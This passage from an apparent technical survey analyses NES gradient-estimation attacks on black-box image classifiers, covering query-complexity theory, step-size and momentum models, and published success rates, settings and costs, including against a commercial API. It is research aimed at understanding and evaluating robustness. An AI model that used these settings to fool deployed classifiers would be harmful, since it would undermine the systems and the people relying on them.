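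Other papers on attacks give nearly the same formula for the cosine. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) gives √(q/(D+q−1)) for q random directions of equal length in D dimensions. For 25 directions, this agrees with the figure above to four decimal places. *QEBA* (2020), which describes a label-only attack, gives √(B/m) times a constant between 2/π and 1 for B mutually perpendicular directions in m dimensions. It gives a cosine of only around 0.02 for 100 directions and images of 224 × 224 pixels.

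*A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) reports that the distribution of the random directions is largely unimportant. The formulas are consistent with this, since changing from Gaussian noise to directions of equal length only changes the +1 in the denominator to −1, which is negligible beside 268,203.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which applies the mirrored estimator to software that reads text in images, notes that using q directions requires 2q queries per step, whatever the size of the image. But the estimate is less accurate for larger images. For a fixed number of queries, its cosine with the true gradient falls as 1/√d, so an image with four times as many pixels gives half the cosine.

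### Why the theory asks for millions of pairs

Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions have no theoretical or practical advantage over finite differences in standard optimisation methods. They base this on the number of pairs needed to satisfy

‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ θ‖g‖ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The norm condition requires the error of a gradient estimate to be at most θ times the length of the gradient, with probability at least 1 − δ. With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error must be no more than half as long as the gradient in at least nine estimates out of ten. Convergence proofs for line-search methods, which try several step lengths and keep one that improves the function enough, rely on conditions of this kind. In simplified form, about 36d/(δθ²) pairs of samples per estimate are enough to meet the condition, where d is the number of input values. That is about 390 million pairs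 for Inception-v3, yet attacks succeed with a few dozen per estimate.

Part of this gap arises because the bound is loose. The constant 36 has to work for every dimension d from 4 upwards. For large d, the more detailed bound from Berahas and colleagues has a constant close to 9, which lowers the figure to about 97 million. The factor 1/δ comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for almost any distribution and is often very loose. Berahas and colleagues think this dependence on δ is probably too pessimistic.

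The exact error formula for a constant slope gives a much lower figure, with the typical error falling to 0.5‖g‖ at k = 4(d+1), or about 1.07 million pairs. This agrees with a simulation by Berahas and colleagues, who made 10,000 estimates of the gradient of a linear function of 32 inputs. With 128 directions, four per input, the error was below half the gradient's length about half the time.

They could prove only that a still lower number is necessary, (1 − 2√δ)(d+1)/θ², or about 394,000 pairs. Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues (2019) had said in an earlier paper, *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization*, that the number must exceed 2d/(δθ²), which would be about 21 million.

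Even a million pairs is about 40,000 times more than 25. This gap remains because the norm condition is much stricter than an attack requires. An error of at most half the gradient's length keeps the estimate within 30 degrees of the true gradient and roughly the right length. An attack only needs an angle below 90 degrees, because a small enough step in any such direction raises F.

NES meets this weaker requirement almost automatically. With exact scores and a small σ, ĝ·g is the average of (g·u)² over the sampled directions, which is never negative. In the 32-input simulation, the error of an estimate from a single direction was never shorter than the gradient, so the estimate failed the norm condition for every θ below 1, but it still pointed uphill.

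Most of the error is therefore at right angles to g. The 25-pair estimate is about 104 times as long as the gradient, and nearly all of that length is in these perpendicular directions. To first order, F doesn't change along them, but how well this approximation holds depends on the step size.

### From a weak direction to useful signs

The attack moves the picture using only the signs of ĝ, which can turn an uphill estimate into a downhill step, as in the two-pixel example in the previous section. This is much less likely with many pixels. Suppose all 268,203 slopes have the same size. With 25 pairs, each estimated sign then has about a 50.4% chance of being right, so right signs outnumber wrong ones by about 2,070 on average. If the signs were pure guesses, the difference would typically be around 520 in either direction.

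The same calculation shows why random directions work better than single pixels under an ℓ∞ bound. An attacker could use the same 50 queries to take two-sided differences for 25 randomly chosen pixels. The average squared cosine would be 25/268,203, almost the same as for NES, but the attacker would know 25 signs for certain and nothing about the other pixels. Because the bound limits how far each pixel can move, changing only 25 can't achieve much. If every pixel moves by the same amount, the NES estimate, with 2,070 more right signs than wrong ones, raises F about 80 times as much as 25 right signs alone.

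In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient estimate an attack needs. They took a single signed step of ε = 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using the gradient's true sign for a random 20% of the values and a random sign for the rest. More than 60% of the pictures were misclassified. This is good evidence that a poor gradient estimate can be enough, but it doesn't show that one as poor as NES's would be. About 60% of the signs in the test were right, since half the random ones were correct by chance, compared with 50.4% for NES with 25 pairs and equal slopes. NES has to take many steps to make up the difference.

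Bollapragada, Karamanli and Wild (2024) found a related pattern in *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies*, when they compared gradient estimates on logistic regression and nonlinear least-squares problems with noisy function values. Random smoothing did better than differences along randomly chosen coordinates when the number of directions was below a threshold, and worse when it was above. The pattern was clearest when the dimension was large. Attacks on full-sized images use very few directions for their dimension, but the test problems are too different from a classifier's loss to settle which method an attacker should choose.

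### The cost of dimension

A weak gradient estimate still increases the number of iterations needed. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) proved that, for convex functions, a method using random Gaussian directions usually needs at most d times as many iterations as one using the true gradient. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is also a global one. The result holds for both smooth convex functions and those with kinks.

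The factor d comes from the length of the estimate. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, gives the average squared length of an estimate from one direction as d times that of the true gradient (exactly d + 2 times for a constant slope). Almost all of this is sideways movement, perpendicular to the true gradient, and over a long step the function's curvature makes sideways movement reduce progress. The method therefore has to take steps about d times shorter and needs about d times as many.

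Each of these iterations uses only two function values, whereas finite differences need about d or 2d for one gradient. In the worst case, random directions therefore need roughly the same total number of queries as finite differences, spread over many small steps. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* adds that no method that learns about the function through paired observations can improve on this linear dependence on d for every function in the class.

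A classifier's loss isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that Nesterov and Spokoiny also proved results for non-convex functions, including perhaps the first worst-case guarantee for non-smooth ones. For smooth non-convex functions, *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) describes an improved analysis, in which the method needs a number of iterations proportional to d/τ² to bring the average squared length of the gradient below τ².

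These guarantees are about reaching a point where the function is nearly flat, not about changing a label. An attack can stop as soon as the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, perhaps long before the loss flattens out. It could also get stuck in a flat region where the label is still correct. Nesterov and Spokoiny's result explains why dimension matters, but we can't use it to predict how many queries a particular image will take.

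### Is NES the best possible estimate?

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that NES is essentially optimal. They define the attacker's problem as finding a unit vector that maximizes the expected inner product with the true gradient, given a limited number of queries. They compare NES with least squares, a standard way to recover an unknown vector from measurements.

Suppose the attacker has measured the slope along k random directions. Put the directions into the rows of a matrix A, scaled so that each has an average squared length of 1, and write y = Ag for the measured slopes. The two estimates are:

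- NES: Aᵀy, the sum of the directions weighted by their slopes.
- Least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y, the shortest vector that agrees with every measured slope.

The estimates differ only by the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹, which corrects for overlap between the directions. If the rows of A had length 1 and were at right angles, AAᵀ would be the identity matrix and the estimates would be the same. Random directions in a very high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the claim is plausible.

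The numerical bound that Ilyas and colleagues give doesn't show that the NES and least-squares estimates are close. For d = 300,000 and 100 queries, which they treat as 100 measured slopes, they state that the product of the least-squares estimate with g exceeds that of the NES estimate by at most 1.25‖g‖². But this difference can never exceed ‖g‖². The least-squares estimate is the part of g that lies within the measured directions, so its product with g is at most ‖g‖², and the product for NES is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The bound is therefore vacuous at 100 queries, although Ilyas and colleagues describe it as non-vacuous. The figure of 1.25 also seems too low, since their general formula gives at least 2.5‖g‖² for these numbers.

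At 10 queries their bound is 0.5‖g‖², which is below the trivial limit but still about 15,000 times larger than the typical size of either product.

The bound is loose mainly because of one step in the proof. The difference between the two products is at most the size of (AAᵀ)⁻¹ − I times ‖Ag‖², the sum of the k squared slopes. Each squared slope averages ‖g‖²/d, so the sum averages (k/d)‖g‖², or ‖g‖²/3,000 for 100 slopes. Ilyas and colleagues bound a single squared slope and then multiply by d instead of k, which makes the result 3,000 times too large.

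Correcting that factor reduces the bound from 1.25‖g‖² to about 0.0004‖g‖². The new bound is no longer trivial, but the two products are only about 0.0003‖g‖², so it doesn't show that they are close. A sharper estimate of the other factor does show this. By standard results for a Gaussian matrix of this shape, the size of (AAᵀ)⁻¹ − I is about 2√(k/d), or 4%, so the products differ by at most about 4% of their own value.

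The two estimates' cosines with the true gradient are even closer, and only the cosine matters once the estimate is scaled to unit length. It is about √(k/d) for least squares and about √(k/(k+d+1)) for NES. With k = 100 slopes and d = 300,000 inputs, these are 0.018257 and 0.018254. So the conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues holds when k is much smaller than d, although their published bound doesn't prove it. It fails as k approaches d. With exact scores and as many independent directions as inputs, least squares recovers the gradient perfectly, while the NES estimate has a cosine of 0.71.

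Ilyas and colleagues also consider whether least squares is optimal. One of their theorems uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for unbiased estimates. But with fewer slopes than pixels, least squares is biased for a given set of directions, because it leaves out the part of g that the measurements missed. For this case they cite a 1994 result by Ron Meir that least squares has the smallest variance among estimates that fit all the measurements.

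A more direct argument assumes that, before any queries, the gradient g is equally likely to point in any direction. The k slopes determine the part of g within the span of the measured directions, and the rest could point anywhere at right angles to them. Any guess about the rest is as likely to hurt as to help, so the best estimate is the known part, which is the least-squares estimate. Whichever k directions the attacker picks, they capture on average a fraction k/d of the gradient's squared length, so no method can have an average cosine above √(k/d).

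This limit depends on the number of slopes measured, not the number of queries. With 50 queries, a one-sided estimate would measure 49 slopes instead of 25 and raise the cosine from 0.0097 to about 0.0135, if σ is small enough for curvature not to matter and the scores are precise enough for a σ that small.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and show that the assumption is false for photographs, because the gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels and from one step of an attack to the next. Later attacks use these similarities to get past the limit.

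## Theory: step size, samples per step and total queries

With 25 mirrored pairs, an NES estimate for an Inception-v3 input image lies about 89.4 degrees from the true gradient. The attack still works because it takes many steps, and each one moves the image slightly in the right direction. The rate of progress depends on the step size η, the samples per step n and the total number of queries.

### Why a nearly random direction is enough

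Suppose the attacker changes x to x + ηĝ, using the estimate itself rather than its signs. To first order, F rises by ηĝ·g, which averages η‖g‖², the same as for a step of ηg along the true gradient. With 25 pairs, the standard deviation of the rise is about 28% of its average (√(2/25)), regardless of how many pixels the image has.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, use a related argument to explain why the same kind of estimate can fine-tune language models with billions of weights. They agree that the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient, but they argue that the effect on the model's outputs depends on the inner products between gradients. Random directions preserve these inner products with an accuracy that depends mainly on the number of directions.

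The estimate is about 104 times as long as the gradient, so curvature limits the attacker to short steps. A perturbation bound may also rule out longer ones.

A signed step has a fixed length, so its gain is small instead. If all slopes have the same size, right signs outnumber wrong ones by 0.77% of the pixels, and the step achieves 0.77% of the gain of a perfect signed step. In the partial-sign experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a single step fooled the network on over 60% of the pictures. That step had about 20% of the first-order effect of a perfect one, because the randomly set signs mostly cancelled.

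Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, correct signs for the 30% of values with the steepest slopes were enough to produce a misclassification rate of about 70%.

A single NES estimate would need about 34,000 queries to reach a 20% margin of right signs over wrong ones, again assuming equal slopes. An attack that uses 50 queries per step has to build up its margin over many steps, which works only if the gradient stays roughly the same from one step to the next. Ilyas and colleagues also measured this, by comparing the true gradients at successive steps of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The cosine similarity was typically about 0.9 at the step size of the 2018 attack. Successive gradients remained correlated even when a single step had an ℓ2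 length of 4.0, a typical bound for the whole change in an ℓ2 attack.

Each step estimates the gradient using new random noise, so the errors tend to cancel across steps, as they do across the samples within a step. The part of each estimate that points along the gradient accumulates over steps.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The total number of queries is n times the number of steps, plus one query per step if the attacker tests each new picture. With 10,000 queries, an attacker can take about 200 steps at n = 50 or about 50 steps at n = 200.

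Quadrupling n doubles the cosine similarity of each estimate but leaves a quarter as many steps. At the same step size, the total first-order progress is therefore halved. A better estimate can justify a longer step, however. With k = n/2 pairs and L as the limit on how fast the gradient changes, a signed step raises F on average by at least about

η√(2k/π) ‖g‖ − Ldη²/2.

The first term is the gain from having more right signs than wrong ones. The second is the largest loss that curvature can cause, since a step that moves every pixel by η has squared length dη². The best step size is √(2k/π) ‖g‖/(Ld), which grows as √n. At that step size, the guaranteed gain is k‖g‖²/(πLd) per step, or ‖g‖²/(2πLd) per query, so the guaranteed gain per query does not depend on n.

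So an attacker who quadruples n and doubles η should do about as well per query, provided k is much smaller than d. This may be why published values of n differ so much. Ilyas and colleagues used a grid search to choose 100 samples per step for ℓ∞ attacks and 10 for ℓ2 attacks.

Large and small batches still have different practical advantages. Testing the new picture after every step uses 2% of the queries at n = 50, but a third of them at n = 2. An attack with large batches also finishes sooner if the service accepts parallel queries. Small batches let the attacker respond sooner when the gradient changes, and stop sooner after a success.

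### A random-walk model of the step size

The perturbation bound adds another limit, which a simple model can illustrate. In this model, the gradient never changes, all 268,203 slopes have the same size, and the attacker uses 25 pairs with exact scores, no momentum and ε = 0.05. These assumptions simplify the arithmetic but don't describe a real network.

Each sign is right with probability about 0.5039, so each pixel makes a slightly biased random walk. At η = 0.01 a pixel has 11 possible positions, from five steps in the wrong direction to five in the right one. If the next step would cross the bound, clipping leaves the pixel where it is.

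After enough rounds, the probability of the pixel being at each position stops changing. Moves in the two directions between any neighbouring positions must then balance, which makes each position 0.50385/0.49615 ≈ 1.0155 times as likely as the next one towards the wrong side. Averaged over the 11 positions, the pixel is 0.154 steps from the centre towards the correct side, a shift of 0.00154, or only 3.1% of ε. The average shift reaches 90% of this value in about 50 rounds, or 2,500 queries, and later queries add almost nothing.

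At η = 0.001 there are 101 positions. The same small bias acts over many more of them, and the useful shift settles at 25% of ε. This takes far longer, because a random walk needs about 100 times as many steps to cover a range that is ten times as wide, measured in steps. The shift is about 18% of ε after 100,000 queries and reaches 90% of its final value only after about 200,000.

The table gives the useful shift as a percentage of ε, without counting the queries used to test each new picture. The last row is for an attacker who uses the entire query budget on one estimate and then changes every pixel by the full 0.05.

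| Setting | 2,500 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50, η = 0.01 | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| n = 200, η = 0.01 | 3.1% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| n = 50, η = 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 18% |
| One estimate, one step of 0.05 | 5.4% | 11% | 33% |

Large steps do better up to about 10,000 queries, and small steps do better after that. Large steps lose information to clipping because once a pixel reaches the bound, further estimates in the same direction don't move it, and a few estimates with the wrong sign can move it back across the range. At η = 0.01, a pixel's position reflects only the last few dozen estimates. Small steps preserve more of the information, but early on they change pixels by much less than the bound allows.

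The single large step wins at every budget only because the model's gradient never changes, whereas a real network's does.

Most of the movement in the first row is noise. Once the walk has settled, a pixel is typically 0.032 from its starting value, while the useful shift is only 0.0015. The noise has little effect on F as long as F is nearly linear. With a slope of 0.001 in each pixel, the noise changes F by about 0.016 in either direction, while the useful shift raises it by 0.41.

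Even so, 0.41 is a small gain. The bagel picture began with F at about −12 for "grand piano", and under these assumptions an attack with n = 50 and η = 0.01 would never make the classifier label it "grand piano". Real targeted attacks with these settings usually succeed, as the experiments in the next section show, so at least one of the assumptions must be too pessimistic.

### Momentum, unequal slopes and smaller steps

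With momentum, the attacker keeps a running average of the gradient estimates, v ← βv + (1 − β)ĝ, and steps along the signs of v instead of those of ĝ. If β = 0.9 and the gradient is constant, v is as accurate as an estimate from 19 times as many pairs, and its cosine similarity with the gradient is 0.042, compared with 0.0097 for ĝ.

In the random-walk model, momentum helps less than it seems to. Successive steps share most of their gradient estimates, so their errors repeat too. At η = 0.01, the pixel positions already reflect the last few dozen estimates, so a momentum average over a similar number should raise the useful shift only slightly above 3%. A longer average, with β = 0.99, would raise it to roughly 10% after 10,000 queries, close to the 11% from the single large step.

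How long old gradient estimates stay useful depends on how the gradient changes over many steps, which a cosine of 0.9 between neighbouring steps doesn't determine. If the cosine falls by the same factor with each further step, gradients 20 steps apart have a cosine of only 0.12. The best possible average of old and new estimates then has a cosine of about 0.022 with the current gradient, and β = 0.9 happens to achieve it. But if the gradients share a fixed component and differ only in a part that changes at every step, all pairs could have a cosine of 0.9, and even very old estimates would remain useful.

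*ZO-AdaMM* (2019) combines momentum with an adaptive step size. In the paper's tests of seven methods on black-box networks, it converged fastest to attacks with the smallest distortion. Because the method combines both changes, this result is only indirect evidence for momentum.

Unequal slopes help the attacker. A pixel whose slope is three times the typical size has about three times the bias towards the right sign, so the estimate is most reliable for the pixels that contribute most to the gain. If 10% of the pixels had equal slopes and the rest had none, the attack at η = 0.01 would settle at nearly 10% of the greatest possible first-order gain, instead of 3.1%. Real gradients are probably less extreme. Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that the sizes of the slopes cluster together.

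Reducing the step size during the attack combines the advantages of large and small steps. In the model, an attacker who starts at η = 0.01 and switches to 0.001 after 2,500 queries has a useful shift of 2.8% at the switch, roughly 4% after 10,000 queries and about 17% after 100,000. At each point, this is close to or above the shift from the better of the two fixed step sizes.

None of these changes alone explains why attacks succeed so quickly. The model also rules out slopes that steepen as the picture approaches the target class, and its slope size of 0.001 was arbitrary.

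### Convergence results for zeroth-order sign descent

The closest published theory is for ZO-signSGD, which Sijia Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*. This is not the group behind the transfer experiments described earlier. Like the NES attack, the algorithm estimates a gradient from random directions and steps along its signs, but it does not clip the result to a bound. The analysis assumes that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and that its length is bounded. The function need not be convex.

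For a single picture, the argument simplifies as follows. Let f be a loss that the attacker wants to lower, with gradient g. One signed step gives

f(new x) ≤ f(x) − η g·sign(ĝ) + Ldη²/2.

If every sign were right, g·sign(ĝ) would equal ‖g‖₁, the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. Each wrong sign subtracts twice the size of its slope. A sign can be wrong only if the error at that pixel is at least as large as the slope, so Markov's inequality limits the probability to the average size of the error divided by the size of the slope. Adding up the steps, with η = 1/√(dT) for T steps, gives

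average of ‖g‖₁ ≤ √(d/T) × (f at the start − lowest f + L/2) + 2√d × (typical length of ĝ − g).

The first term shrinks as the attack takes more steps, but the second shrinks only with more directions per step. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method may converge only to a neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, whose size depends on the number of directions.

For an image attack, this neighbourhood is too large to be informative. With 25 pairs the typical error is 104‖g‖, so the second term is about 207√d ‖g‖, while ‖g‖₁ is at most √d ‖g‖. The inequality gives no useful bound for the attack until k exceeds 4d, or about 1.07 million pairs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, list a smaller error for ZO-signSGD, of order √(d/T) + √(d/b) for b directions per step, but √(d/b) is still above 100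 at b = 25.

Markov's inequality is the weak step in the argument. For equal slopes and 25 pairs, it bounds the probability of a wrong sign by 83, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The true probability is 0.496.

Other proofs start from the probability that a sign is correct. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) credits Safaryan and Richtárik (2021) with guarantees that require each sign to be correct more than half the time. NES meets this condition when the scores are exact and σ is very small. Given the slopes along the sampled directions, the estimate for any pixel is Gaussian, and its mean has the same sign as the true slope, so the correct sign is always more likely. The probability is only slightly above half, but the fixed error term is gone. Only the curvature term remains, and the attacker can shrink it by taking smaller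 steps.

*Enhancing SignSGD* (2026) reaches a similar result for training with small batches. Under the usual measure of convergence, an error proportional to 1/√n remains for batches of size n. But a measure that gives less weight to slopes hidden by noise falls to zero as 1/√K over K steps. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric with a single peak, and Liu and colleagues warn that gradient estimates from function values may violate this. For example, if an estimate is 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, its average is negative although its sign is usually positive. An attacker who takes the sign of the estimate for each direction and follows the majority would then move the wrong way.

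The rates stated in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle* imply that sign descent needs d times as many iterations with estimated gradients as with true gradients to reach the same error, because the error after T iterations falls as √d/√T instead of 1/√T. The paper's abstract gives the factor as √d, but its conclusion describes a slowdown proportional to d. *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order (Stochastic) Gradient Descent* (2026) also lists query counts proportional to d for earlier results on gradient descent without signs.

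Liu and colleagues also prove that mirrored pairs have the same convergence rate as one-sided differences. They compared the two in attacks on ten pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, one per class. To equalise the queries per step, they used nine one-sided directions for ZO-signSGD and five mirrored pairs for the NES version. On MNIST, ZO-signSGD took 103 steps on average to find its first adversarial example, and NES took 227. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 250 and 363. Using nine directions instead of five should improve the cosine similarity by a factor of about 1.34. That accounts for most of the gap on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, and ten pictures per dataset are too few to tell whether the rest is due to chance.

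## Experiments on public classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues published the first results for the attack in December 2017. They attacked Inception-v3 and the CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and Wagner had used. For each network, they took 1,000 random test images and gave each a random target class. The perturbation bound was 0.05, and an attack ended when it succeeded or had used a million queries.

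The attacks reached the target class 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, with a mean of 4,910 queries, and 99.2% of the time on ImageNet, with a mean of 24,780. The ImageNet mean is less than a twentieth of the 536,406 queries needed to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel, and at Clarifai's price that many queries would cost under $60 per image.

### Easy and hard pictures

The ICML version gives the same success rate for ImageNet, but reports a median of 11,550 queries instead of a mean. The mean is more than twice this median, so if both figures describe the same runs, the harder half of the pictures used most of the queries. In that case, the easier half took at most 5.8 million of the 24.8 million queries used on all 1,000 pictures, and the harder half averaged at least 38,000 each.

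Failed attacks may explain part of the gap. Eight ImageNet attacks failed after using the full million queries, and Ilyas and colleagues don't state whether the mean includes them. If it does, they account for about 8,000 of the 24,780 mean queries, and the successful attacks averaged about 16,900. On CIFAR-10, four failures would account for 4,000 of the 4,910, and the successful attacks would average about 910.

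A later replication fits this reading. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) repeated the targeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a cap of 100,000 queries, and succeeded on 99.7% of them. The successful attacks took a median of 12,650 queries and a mean of 16,284, so very few pictures seem to need between 100,000 and a million. The replication isn't fully independent, because the team adjusted the NES settings to match the published results.

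The two datasets also allow a rough check of how the number of queries grows with dimension. An ImageNet picture for Inception-v3 has 87 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 picture, but the mean query count was only five times as high, or about 18 times if the means include failed attacks. Both ratios are well below the proportional increase in the worst-case theory. The networks and the number of classes also differ, so dimension can't be the only influence.

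### Examples that survive rotation

An adversarial example often stops working when someone rotates or otherwise transforms the picture. In the same December 2017 paper, Ilyas and colleagues combined NES with Expectation over Transformation, a method that raises the target label's average log-probability over many random transformations of the picture. They used rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, doubled the perturbation bound to 0.1 and attacked 10 ImageNet pictures. Each attack ran until the classifier gave the target label to more than 90% of 100 random rotations.

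The classifier gave the finished images the target label under 95.7% of random rotations on average. Each image took an average of 3.78 million queries, about 150 times as many as the ordinary attack, even though the limit on the size of the change was twice as loose. One likely reason is that the attacker can only estimate the average over rotations by sampling, which adds noise to every gradient estimate.

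The 95.7% is less impressive than it sounds because the stopping rule let an attack finish successfully only after it had passed 90%. The experiment does show that an attacker can build a rotation-tolerant example using only the classifier's scores. Ten pictures are too few to tell how often this works, and each would have cost about $9,000 at Clarifai's price.

### The published settings

Ilyas and colleagues list the same settings for all the images in their ICML experiment. For *Prior Convictions*, they chose settings by grid search for untargeted attacks with at most 10,000 queries, and they report different values for the two norms.

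| Experiment | Norm | σ | n | η | Query cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2018, targeted | ℓ∞ | 0.001 | 50 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| *Prior Convictions*, untargeted | ℓ∞ | not listed | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| *Prior Convictions*, untargeted | ℓ2 | not listed | 10 | 0.3 | 10,000 |

The step sizes for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks are on different scales. An ℓ∞ step moves every value by 0.01, so its ℓ2 length is 0.01 × √268,203, or about 5.2. In an ℓ2 attack, η is the ℓ2 length of the whole step, so a step of 0.3 moves a typical value by 0.0006.

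The attacks probably differ in n because they lose the benefit of their earlier steps at different rates. In the constant-gradient model of the previous section, an ℓ∞ attack with η = 0.01 gets nearly all of its eventual gain within about 50 steps. After that, only better gradient estimates help, which favours a larger n.

An ℓ2 attack with steps of 0.3 keeps its earlier progress for longer. Its steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so T steps move the image about 0.3 × √T. The attack takes roughly 180 steps to reach a bound of 4.0, which Ilyas and colleagues call typical. In the same model, it takes about 750 steps to get 90% of the eventual gain. With the tuned values of n, the ℓ∞ attack therefore levels off after about 5,000 queries and the ℓ2 attack after about 7,500, both within the cap of 10,000.

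This explanation is untested, because Ilyas and colleagues report only the best-performing settings, not how well the others performed. The smaller cap alone also cannot explain the change from n = 50 to n = 100, since the goal changed from targeted to untargeted at the same time.

Later work has often reused these numbers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets σ = 0.001 and uses 100 random vectors per estimate. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2020) keeps σ = 0.001, n = 50 and η = 0.01 for ℓ∞ attacks. But for ℓ2 attacks it uses a step of 2.0, nearly seven times the step in *Prior Convictions*, with a bound of 4.6, so about five steps are enough to reach the bound.

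### Untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries

Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries, but a cap of 10,000 queries makes failures much more common. Three groups attacked ImageNet classifiers with this cap and ε = 0.05. The table gives the failure rate of NES, followed by the mean number of queries.

| Source | Pictures | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 10,000 | 22.2%; 1,735 | 10.4%; 1,397 | 10.5%; 764 |
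| *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* | 10,000 | 19.7%; 1,660 | – | – |
| Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* | 1,000 | 13.2%; 1,763 | 8.7%; 1,335 | 6.5%; 918 |

Ilyas and colleagues tuned their settings on Inception-v3 and reused them unchanged on ResNet-50 and VGG16, which were still easier to attack. Both networks normally take smaller images, of 224 × 224 pixels, which probably helps the attack. Since the size is the same for both, it can't explain why VGG16 needed only about half as many queries as ResNet-50.

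The failure rates for Inception-v3 range from 13.2% to 22.2%, a much wider spread than chance would produce with samples of this size. The choice of pictures and differences between copies of the network may both matter. Wang used the settings "suggested" for each attack without listing them, and describes NES in its original form, with the Fisher matrix, so it isn't clear which version produced these results. So even when two papers use the same norm, bound and cap, a difference of several percentage points between them may have little to do with the attack.

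NES succeeds less often when the bound on the image change is tighter. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* retuned NES for each smaller bound, but its success rate still fell from 80.3% to 74.8% at ε = 0.03 and to 48.2% at ε = 0.01. White-box PGD succeeded on at least 99.5% of the pictures at every bound, so almost all of them had an adversarial example within the bound, but NES failed to find many of these in 10,000 queries.

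### Varying the noise scale

Few published experiments change one NES setting and hold the others fixed. Wang's comparison varies only the settings of a rival method, Square Attack, so it doesn't show how NES settings affect the results.

The clearest test of σ is in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*. Jamie Hayes attacked 1,000 ImageNet-like pictures, with ε = 0.05 and a cap of a million queries. The target was always the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which should be harder to reach than a random class. The table shows success rates and median queries for mirrored NES and for one-sided SPSA, which replaces Gaussian noise with random values of +1 and −1.

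| σ | Mirrored NES | One-sided SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%; 14,815 | 9.88%; 50,206 |
| 0.001 | 100%; 17,723 | 91.59%; 23,816 |
| 0.0001 | 100%; 20,222 | 99.89%; 10,244 |

For mirrored NES, reducing σ by a factor of 100 raised the median by only 36%. Mirrored pairs with two other noise distributions showed the same pattern, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. These results are consistent with the lower end of the middle range that theory predicts for σ, but they don't show where the upper end is, because the largest σ tested performed best.

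Setting σ = 0.01 worked well even though the worst-case bound, with M = 1 as in the earlier example, allows a bias about 50 times as long as the gradient. Either the curvature of the loss changes much more slowly than M = 1 allows, or its effects mostly cancel out.

At σ = 0.01, one-sided differences almost always failed, which suggests that curvature is strong at that distance and that mirrored pairs cancel most of it. At σ = 0.0001, the one-sided attack needed only about half as many queries as mirrored SPSA, whose median was 19,916. Theory predicts this saving because one-sided differences measure nearly twice as many directions per query. An attacker with very precise scores could therefore do better without mirroring, but would have to choose σ carefully.

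The note doesn't give n or η, so readers can't tell from it whether the best σ depends on them. A success rate over 1,000 pictures must be a multiple of 0.1%, so figures such as 91.59% imply that Hayes left some pictures out of the count.

Other researchers have used much larger values of σ. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020) sets σ = 0.1 for undefended networks, with n = 50 and η = 0.01. *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021) tries σ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with n = 50 and keeps the most successful value for each model. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically shifts a colour value by about 25 levels out of 255, well beyond the usual perturbation bound. The useful range may therefore extend far above 0.001, but neither paper plots success against σ.

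### Samples per step and step size

The evidence on n is even weaker. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* searched n = 50, 100 and 200 together with three values each of σ and η, but the published comparisons use only the best combination, so we can't tell from them how much an attacker gains by doubling n alone.

Published attacks vary widely in how many queries they use. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses SPSA with batches of 8,192 and at most 100 steps, and many of its attacks finished in fewer than ten. Ten steps take about 82,000 queries, several times the median for a targeted NES attack. A large batch makes more sense for a researcher who is testing a defence and doesn't pay for queries.

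Tu and colleagues use more random directions only after AutoZOOM has found its first adversarial example, when the aim is to improve the picture's quality. This design fits the theory that a poor estimate is enough to make progress, though it doesn't test the effect of n.

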